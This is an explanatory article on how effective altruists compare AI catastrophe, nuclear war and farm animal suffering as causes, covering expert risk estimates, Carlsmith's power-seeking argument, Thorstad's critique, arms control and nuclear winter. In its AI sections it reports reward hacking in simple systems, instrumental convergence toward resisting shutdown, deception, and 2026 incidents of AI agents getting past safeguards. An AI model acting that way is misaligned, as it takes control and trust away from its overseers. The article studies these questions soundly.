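# AI catastrophe, nuclear war and animal suffering: how their claims on money and effort are compared

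## The three causes and the usual way of ranking them

Cause prioritisation means deciding which problems should get the next unit of money or effort, before choosing projects within them. It is most closely associated with effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement that took its name in 2011 and whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. The problems they compare include the danger that advanced artificial intelligence will destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, the danger of nuclear war, and the suffering of animals on farms. They disagree about which of these deserves the next dollar, and some critics think it is a mistake to rank them at all.

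Suppose a donor has $10,000 to give and is considering three organisations. One works to make AI systems safe, another works to lower the chance of nuclear war, and the third campaigns for food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The donor has no personal tie to any of them and wants the money to do the most good. Someone choosing a career faces a similar choice, but with years of work instead of money.

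### The harms

The worry about AI catastrophe is that companies will build systems more capable than people, that those systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that nobody will be able to stop or correct them. The victims would be everyone alive at the time and, on some views, everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Money for AI safety funds technical research on controlling such systems and work on the rules that governments and companies adopt. Because no such catastrophe has happened, every estimate of its probability rests on argument and judgement.

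Nuclear war between major powers is also only a possibility, but the weapons exist and some are ready to fire. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that there were 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total has fallen since the end of the cold war because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than they deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects that trend to reverse in the coming years. New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Donors in this field pay for work such as arms control research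 and better communication between governments in a crisis. A war would endanger people in the target countries and, if it disrupted food supplies, many far outside them.

The hens are suffering now. The Humane League, a charity that campaigns against cages, says over four billion hens live in cages too small for them to stretch their wings, and links the cages to stress, reproductive disease and weak bones. Campaigners press companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and then to keep the promise. More than 3,400 companies have made one, according to *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), a summary of research commissioned by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. The cage-free share of hens has risen from 10% to 46% in the United States and from 42% to 64% in Europe, partly because of laws against cages. According to *Crunch time for cage-free*,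 well over 300 million birds had been spared life in a cage by mid-2025, though they still live on farms and are still slaughtered.

Hens are a small part of animal farming. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which draws on United Nations data, puts the number of land animals slaughtered in 2024 at 87.9 billion, most of them chickens. That was about 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Far fewer are alive at any one time, since most chickens on factory farms live less than two months. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) roughly estimates that 23 billion land animals are on factory farms at once, about 74% of all farmed land animals, and describes the global data as poor. Aquatic animals outnumber all of these. Fishcount estimates that farms killed 133 billion fish (range 86 to 181 billion) and 630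 billion crustaceans (range 310 to 950 billion) in 2022. The relevant figure for the donor with $10,000 is still the four billion caged hens, because those are the animals the campaign can reach.

### Why one movement holds all three

Effective altruists believe in impartiality, the principle that a person's suffering counts no less because they are far from the donor. The philosopher Peter Singer argued for this in a 1972 essay on famine, and in *Animal Liberation* (1975) he argued for taking animal suffering seriously. Many effective altruists also extend impartiality to people not yet born. In the late 2000s, three groups began to mix: people who evaluated charities for the global poor, people who promoted pledges to give and careers chosen for their impact, and people around Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area who worried about advanced AI and human extinction.

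The list of causes is partly accidental. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable options, describes a movement that began with global health and then added catastrophic risks and animal welfare without first comparing the causes systematically, largely because of what research was available and where early members lived. By its analysis, even in 2025 only 2% of the movement's effort on setting priorities went to comparing specific projects across causes. The rest went to choosing between broad causes or between projects within one cause.

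AI and nuclear war came to be grouped together in public debate in a different way. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers, executives and other public figures. They agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples of comparable risks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

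The sentence gives no probability or sum of money, and it does not rank AI above or below nuclear war. It does not mention animals either, but Singer signed it, so signing it is compatible with caring about them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of American voters agreed with the wording in a July 2023 poll, against about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Neither result helps a donor much in working out what an extra dollar would do.

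### The units of the comparison

Expected value is the usual way to compare a certain benefit with an uncertain one. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A project with a 10% chance of solving a whole problem then has the same expected value as one that is sure to solve a tenth of it. Someone who dislikes gambling with charitable money may still prefer the second project.

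Health economists measure harm in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy human life lost. If someone who would have lived in good health to 80 dies at 30, the loss is 50 DALYs. An illness that takes away a fifth of a person's health for five years causes a loss of one DALY. Some writers use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which can be treated here as years of healthy life gained. Both units measure human health, so to express a caged hen's suffering in DALYs, someone must first decide how an animal's experiences compare with a person's. They usually do this with a welfare range, which is the gap between the best and worst experiences the animal can have, as a fraction of the same gap in humans.

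The usual unit for changes in extinction risk is the basis point, one hundredth of a percentage point. Lowering the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.99% is a cut of one basis point, or one chance in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, that cut prevents 800,000 deaths in expectation, not counting future generations. Changes in risk too small to observe can therefore look very valuable in these calculations.

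Disasters also differ in whether humanity can recover from them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished "terminal" disasters, which annihilate their victims or cripple them irreversibly, from "endurable" ones, which people can recover from or find ways to live with. In the standard definition, from his 2013 paper *Existential Risk*, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. As Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early. A global catastrophe, by contrast, kills a large share of humanity, but civilisation may still recover.

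A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if it led to extinction or if the survivors never recovered most of humanity's potential. An AI takeover that killed nobody could still be existential if people permanently lost control of their future. Factory farming is neither kind of catastrophe, however many animals it harms, so a donor who counts only reductions in existential risk will find little reason to fund farm animal welfare.

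### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually begin with three properties of a problem: how big it is, how easily more work would solve it, and how little work it already gets. Many people use these as a loose checklist. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that gives career advice, turns them into a product, with "solvability" as its word for tractability:

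- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels out the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra dollar. This is the cost-effectiveness the donor wanted to know, and the framework lets donors estimate it in pieces when nobody can measure it directly.

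In a hypothetical example of this method, disease B does ten times as much harm as disease A, and doubling the money spent on either disease would remove a tenth of the harm it causes.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy life lost each year | 10 million DALYs | 100 million DALYs |
| Share removed if spending doubled | 10% | 10% |
| Present yearly spending | $100 million | $10 billion |
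| Increase from an extra $1 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| DALYs averted by that $1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost per DALY averted | $100 | $1,000 |

An extra $1 million for disease A raises spending on it by 1%, which removes 0.1% of its 10 million DALYs, or 10,000 DALYs. The same $1 million raises spending on disease B by a much smaller percentage and removes a tenth as many DALYs, even though B is a far larger problem.

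The table divides the benefit of a doubling equally among the added dollars. But returns usually diminish, because funders take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* treats a logarithmic curve as the most plausible, which means that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. On that curve, the first extra $1 million does about 1.4 times as much good as the table shows for both diseases, so A keeps its tenfold lead.

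Childhood vaccination addresses a large problem, but small donors have few opportunities left to help. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that expanding coverage in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. The cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. Vaccines are still as useful, but large funders such as Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, have taken up the cheap opportunities, leaving no obvious ones for individual donors. Ageing is a poor choice for a different reason. It lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and few institutes work directly on its causes, but many scientists think those causes are very hard to treat. Neglect counts in a problem's favour only when other funders have avoided it for bad reasons.

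The same product applies to AI and nuclear war if the problem is expressed as a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% and that doubling the field's budget would remove a tenth of it. Doubling the budget would then lower the chance by half a percentage point. Campaigners have worked against nuclear war since the 1950s and against AI catastrophe for a much shorter time. This is only a weak reason to expect cheaper opportunities in AI, since nobody has measured what a doubling achieves in either field.

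Scale is even harder to compare, because the three problems do different kinds of harm. 80,000 Hours uses a scoring table in which every two points stand for a factor of ten. It gives 16 points to eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics, which it treats as equivalent to cutting extinction risk by ten percentage points, and 2 points to turning 10,000 people vegan. The first achievement therefore counts as ten million times as large as the second, and anyone who uses the table accepts an exchange rate between extinction and animal suffering before looking at any project. 80,000 Hours presents these rates as its own judgement calls and describes them as extremely uncertain. Its totals also imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it does not believe the real differences are that large.

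The ranking also depends on how broadly someone defines each problem. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole, because it is one of the best areas to work on within it. The donor's three options differ in breadth in the same way. "AI safety" and "nuclear risk reduction" are whole fields, with good and bad projects in them, while cage-free campaigns are a single tactic that advocates chose because it seemed to work. A fair comparison would be between the best available AI and nuclear projects and cage-free campaigns. Davis, in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, points out that a cause can do well on all three factors and still contain projects that achieve little or do harm.

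### What the rankings turn on

Most disagreements about the donor's $10,000 come down to four matters, one of which is probability. Nobody disputes that hens live in cages, but informed people differ widely about how likely an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war is, and how likely either would be to end civilisation.

How much spending helps is a separate question from how grave a danger is, since money may not be able to reduce a grave danger. The results of cage-free campaigns can be counted. The Humane League estimates that its campaigns spared about two hens from cages per dollar between 2015 and 2024. At that rate, the donor's gift would spare some 20,000 hens. The figure is self-reported. It is also an average over a decade, so the next dollar may do better or worse, depending on how many willing companies remain and how many others already fund the work. No comparable count exists for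 AI or nuclear risk, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented.

People who agree on every fact can still rank the causes in opposite orders if they disagree about whose welfare counts, and by how much. For example, 20,000 hens may outweigh a good deal of human benefit if a hen's suffering counts for a modest fraction of a person's, but not if it counts for nothing. The difficulty is greater with future people, because longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, would count far more people than the eight billion now alive.

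Donors also differ in how they treat uncertainty. The $10,000 for hens will very probably help some hens. The same amount spent on AI safety or nuclear risk will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe occurs, and its expected value comes from the tiny chance that it will. Some donors accept that gamble because they calculate that its expected value is higher. Others give extra weight to the likelihood of achieving nothing, or doubt that anyone can predict a grant's long-run effects well enough to calculate its expected value.

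## What estimates of the risk from advanced AI rest on

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so people estimate the risk by polling AI researchers, asking experienced forecasters, multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to disaster, or stating a personal judgement. Typical answers run from well under 1% to about 50%. Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some of it arises because people are answering different questions. One group may be estimating the chance that everyone dies by 2100, and another the chance that a million people die by 2030.

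### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030.

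Assuming no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or skill in designing weapons, and 21% from people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The average was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions, the two highest averages fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

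These numbers are far higher than most estimates of the risk of extinction, but they cover much milder outcomes. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. A wave of cybercrime that cost more than $100 billion would qualify even if it killed no one. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and some had volunteered, so Saeri and colleagues warn that they may be more worried than AI experts in general. The scale did not include harm to animals, and no one asked the experts which precautions would work, which is what a donor most needs to know.

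The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, set a much higher bar. It runs a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers from the experts:

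| If AI progress up to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI can match or surpass the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. The median expert gave a much higher probability, 62%, to a smaller AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

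The estimate that drew most public attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at the AI company Anthropic that studies alignment. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In September Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), but worried about systems that might soon improve themselves.

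Hubinger works close to the technology, which is a reason to take him seriously, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. Axios adds that inside AI companies a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Other well-known estimates rest on the same kind of judgement and do not all concern the same event. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which could include many outcomes less severe than extinction.

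### The survey behind the 5% figure

Many discussions of AI risk start from a 5% chance of catastrophe. That number comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Each respondent received one of several versions of the questions at random. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It set no date, and everyone could survive the disempowerment it described.

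The 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Across the different wordings, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Although 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

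Another pair of questions shows how much such answers depend on wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If a change of wording can move a forecast by almost seventy years, the 5% figure should not be read as a measurement.

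Estimates depend just as much on who answers. Kestin and Soares asked the audience at their Harvard event a slightly reworded version of the extinction question before the event began, and the mean answer was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. Kauk put the original question to 241 language models, and the median answer was 10%. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' had, but this agreement adds little evidence because the models were probably trained on the published polls.

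### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Surveys usually take a few minutes and offer no reward for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix both problems with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in risks such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and revised their numbers. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

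Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also had participants predict what the other forecasters would say, and scored them on that. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cautions that the superforecasters beat the specialists on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often talked to one another before.

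These were the median forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

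After months of discussion, the specialists still put the chance of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Doubters argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because people would fight back and millions live in remote places that an AI system would have little reason to reach. Others replied that an advanced system would have many possible weapons, including engineered diseases, and might need to succeed only once.

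The two groups also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, but this explains only a small part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers told participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, so the comparison with the earlier figures is rough. Even so, the specialists' median was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups made the same assumption about AI.

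The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers 38 resolved questions on several subjects, found the two groups about equally accurate overall.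 It also found no link between a person's accuracy on those questions and their view of the long-run risks.

The specialists' better record on AI progress weakens any low estimate of extinction risk that depended on AI advancing slowly. Some participants had argued that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time to matter this century. However, the record does not show that the specialists are right about extinction.

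The tournament also asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. This resembles the choice facing the donor in the previous section, except that farm animals were not an option. Both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded relative to the other risks.

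### The argument from capable systems to lost control

Many of these estimates rest on an argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in 2021 as a series of claims about the world by 2070. He gave each claim a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Companies can build powerful, goal-directed AI systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
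| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, with very damaging results | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power, and the loss is an existential catastrophe | about 37% |

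The first four steps multiply to about 14%. Carlsmith's overall estimate was 5%, which implies the 37% in the last row for the final stages of his argument.

Small changes in judgement can change the result a lot. Someone who now treats the first two steps as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets almost 10%. Someone who changes only the third and fourth numbers, cutting each to 10%, gets about 0.2%. This range covers most of the distance between Hubinger and the superforecasters, and much of it comes from the numbers chosen for the middle steps.

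The case for those middle steps starts with how developers train AI. They reward a system for behaviour they can measure, which may differ from what they want. In one experiment, a system rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. One that was trained to open chests with keys learned to seek the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

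On this argument, a mistaken goal is dangerous because of what Bostrom called instrumental convergence. A system will usually do better at achieving any goal if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A very capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to gather power and resist correction, even without any hostility to people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that such systems could copy themselves and come to outnumber humans, and argue that competition between the United States and China could push developers to cut corners on safety.

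### The challenge to the middle steps

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to support the argument for AI catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad finds no good argument for that claim.

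Thorstad thinks the training failures are too minor to support the conclusions drawn from them. The tomato and key systems were very simple, while a language model learns from text on nearly everything people know, including ethics. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong.

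Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent moving between states and collecting a reward in each. They define the agent's power in a state *s* roughly as how well it could expect to do from there:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which does not count as power over the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter, and E averages over the different rewards the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

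Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the states. They prove that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer under most shuffles, and that keeping options open tends to be the best policy. For example, in a simplified case, an agent can either shut down or choose one of nine other final states, and each of the ten carries a different reward. The highest reward lands on shutdown in only a tenth of the shuffles, so the agent does better by staying on in the rest.

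Thorstad does not dispute the theorem, but he denies that it shows much about catastrophe. "Power" in the theorem means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to help humanity would seek it too. Avoiding shutdown is also far less extreme than taking over the world.

He then challenges the counting argument by imagining that the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can only count sheep. In the simplified case, one of ninety such states would have the best reward in ten out of eleven shuffles, so most shuffles would lead the agent to count sheep. Either real agents would behave this way, and engineers have an easy way to make them safe, or they would not, and counting shuffles is a poor guide to their behavior.

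Thorstad's last objection, that developers do not assign goals at random, seems the strongest. There are more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but that does not make a decent person likely to attack her. The likelihood of harm depends on how an agent came to have its values, and the theorem does not take training into account.

### Replies to the challenge

In his fourth step, Carlsmith claims that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, while Thorstad criticizes a claim about a wide range of agents. If companies deploy many powerful systems, a few bad ones might be enough to cause a catastrophe. This makes Carlsmith's argument easier to defend, but it still needs an explanation of why even a few systems would be so badly misaligned. Thorstad says no known training failure comes close to that degree of misalignment.

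Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence on that point. It shows that a model can identify what people consider wrong, but not what it will do when it has a task to finish and the means to finish it. He acknowledges that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would have no reason to say so, which means that a safe system and a deceptive one would both probably give a reassuring answer.

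Not every route to disaster depends on AI systems seeking power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also describes people using AI to make biological weapons, and societies becoming so dependent on AI that they gradually lose the ability to govern themselves. Thorstad's criticism does not address these possibilities. They need separate estimates, and a donor worried about them might choose different projects.

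Another reply concerns the burden of proof. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, though not written as an answer to Thorstad, argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. That 1% is the chance of building the technology, so the chance of extinction would be lower. Thorstad wants the strength of the evidence to match the scale of the political response. Both positions can be right about the evidence, because showing that an argument fails to establish a danger does not show that the danger is negligible.

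### Whether the risk is still speculative

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics of effective altruism describe AI catastrophe as a speculative scenario, and Thorstad uses the same word for future threats of this kind. The word fits some parts of the argument better than others. The first two steps have become much less speculative since 2021. AI has advanced faster than most tournament participants expected, and companies are eager to build more capable systems.

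More evidence on the middle steps came in July 2026, when AI agents got past safeguards in incidents that investigators later examined. Such cases show that agents much more capable than the tomato-watering system can also act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. They are a reason to be less confident that a system that understands its instructions will follow them, and they count against the more reassuring part of Thorstad's case.

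But an agent can break rules to finish a task or score well on a test without wanting lasting power over anyone. Getting past a safeguard is also far easier than defeating every later attempt to regain control. The incidents therefore add little evidence for the final steps of Carlsmith's argument, from misbehaviour to the permanent loss of humanity's future. It is still fair to call those steps "speculative", and surveying more opinions cannot change that.

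The expected benefit of a grant is proportional to the risk estimate the donor uses. A hypothetical grant that removed one billionth of the risk of extinction would prevent 0.8 deaths in expectation if the risk is 10%, but only about 0.03 if it is 0.38%.

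## Nuclear war: the danger to civilisation, and the case for funding it beside AI

"Nuclear war" can mean one warhead fired at a military base, an exchange that starves much of the world, or the end of civilisation. These events have very different probabilities, and the case for funding nuclear work beside AI depends on which of them a donor most wants to prevent. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* collects published estimates and adds some judgements of its own:

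| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Some kind of nuclear war | Typically 0.25% to 2.5% a year, or 20% to 80% this century |
| A nuclear war that kills over a tenth of humanity | About 10% by 2100 |
| An existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war | About 0.01% over the next 100 years, within a range of 0.005% to 1% |

A war that killed several billion people must be less likely than the outcome in the middle row. That outcome still accounts for most of the expected deaths among people alive today, at least 80 million compared with 800,000 from a 0.01% chance of extinction. The last row matters most only to someone who also counts the people who would have lived later.

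### How likely a nuclear war is

Nuclear weapons exploded in war in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023, which gives a crude rate of about 1.3% a year. Most forecasts are lower. In the 2022 tournament described in the previous section, superforecasters put the annual chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people at 0.54%, and nuclear specialists put it at 0.61%. In 2024, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave 0.92% for a detonation as an act of war and 0.28% for a nuclear exchange. The highest figure 80,000 Hours lists is 2.21%, from a 2005 survey that asked experts about any nuclear attack.

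If the risk of nuclear war stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one by 2100 is about 53%. But the risk may not stay constant, and a forecast made during a crisis may not hold for quieter decades.

*Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors (Ruhl, 2023), combined many such estimates and got just under 1% a year. Ruhl puts little faith in the exact number and also cites a range of 0.1% to 10%. Nobody can check these forecasts against a record of nuclear wars, and the eight decades without one may be partly due to luck.

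Close calls are hard to interpret too. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and did not report it, because he suspected a false alarm. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a research rocket for a Trident missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate. Lists of near misses usually include both, but one expert told 80,000 Hours that the 1995 incident was extremely unlikely to have led to war.

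### Arms control since February 2026

All of these forecasts were made before New START expired. The treaty had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and its expiry left them without a shared limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries talked.

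No formal talks followed. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits, and his administration called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. In September a Kremlin spokesman said negotiations on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

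On 19 November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association calls this useful but far from enough, because the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. At the start of December no negotiations were under way.

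The lapse affects the size of a possible war more than its probability. The United States and Russia could each roughly double their deployed warheads within months by loading stored ones onto existing missiles. China had about 500 warheads in 2024, and American defence analysts expected it to have 1,500 by 2035. Larger arsenals do not necessarily make war more likely, but the tensions that lead countries to build them might.

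### The dispute over nuclear winter

In a large nuclear war, hunger could kill more people than the explosions. Burning cities would produce black smoke, which very intense fires might lift into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. There it could block sunlight for years, causing a "nuclear winter" that would cool the Earth and ruin harvests even in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there.

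The main test case is a war between India and Pakistan in which 100 warheads explode, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues modelled this war and found that global temperatures would fall by 1 to 2°C, with effects lasting three to ten years. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, found a drop of at most 0.5°C, mainly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

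The difference starts with the fire. Robock objects that Reisner's team simulated a suburb with less to burn than a dense city, assumed winds that were too strong, and ran the fire for only 40 minutes. The simulation also left out the heat that condensing water adds to a rising plume, which helps carry smoke upwards. Reisner's team replies that Robock and Toon's assumptions are too pessimistic.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) shows that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Reisner's group works at one of those laboratories, Los Alamos. But one of the few outside papers that broadly support Robock and Toon received funding from Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons. These interests are a reason to want independent replication, but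 they don't show which side is right about how a city would burn.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress in 2021, sets out four scenarios for scientists to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations. The committee did not model the scenarios itself or estimate the damage they would cause. It found that some earlier studies had assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. It also found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the harvests, and is greatest for the fires and for how people would respond. Its main recommendation was that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do.

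In *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) interpret the review as support for taking nuclear winter seriously. In their account, famine after a smaller war could threaten one to two billion people. In their largest case, a war between the United States and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and about six billion people starve.

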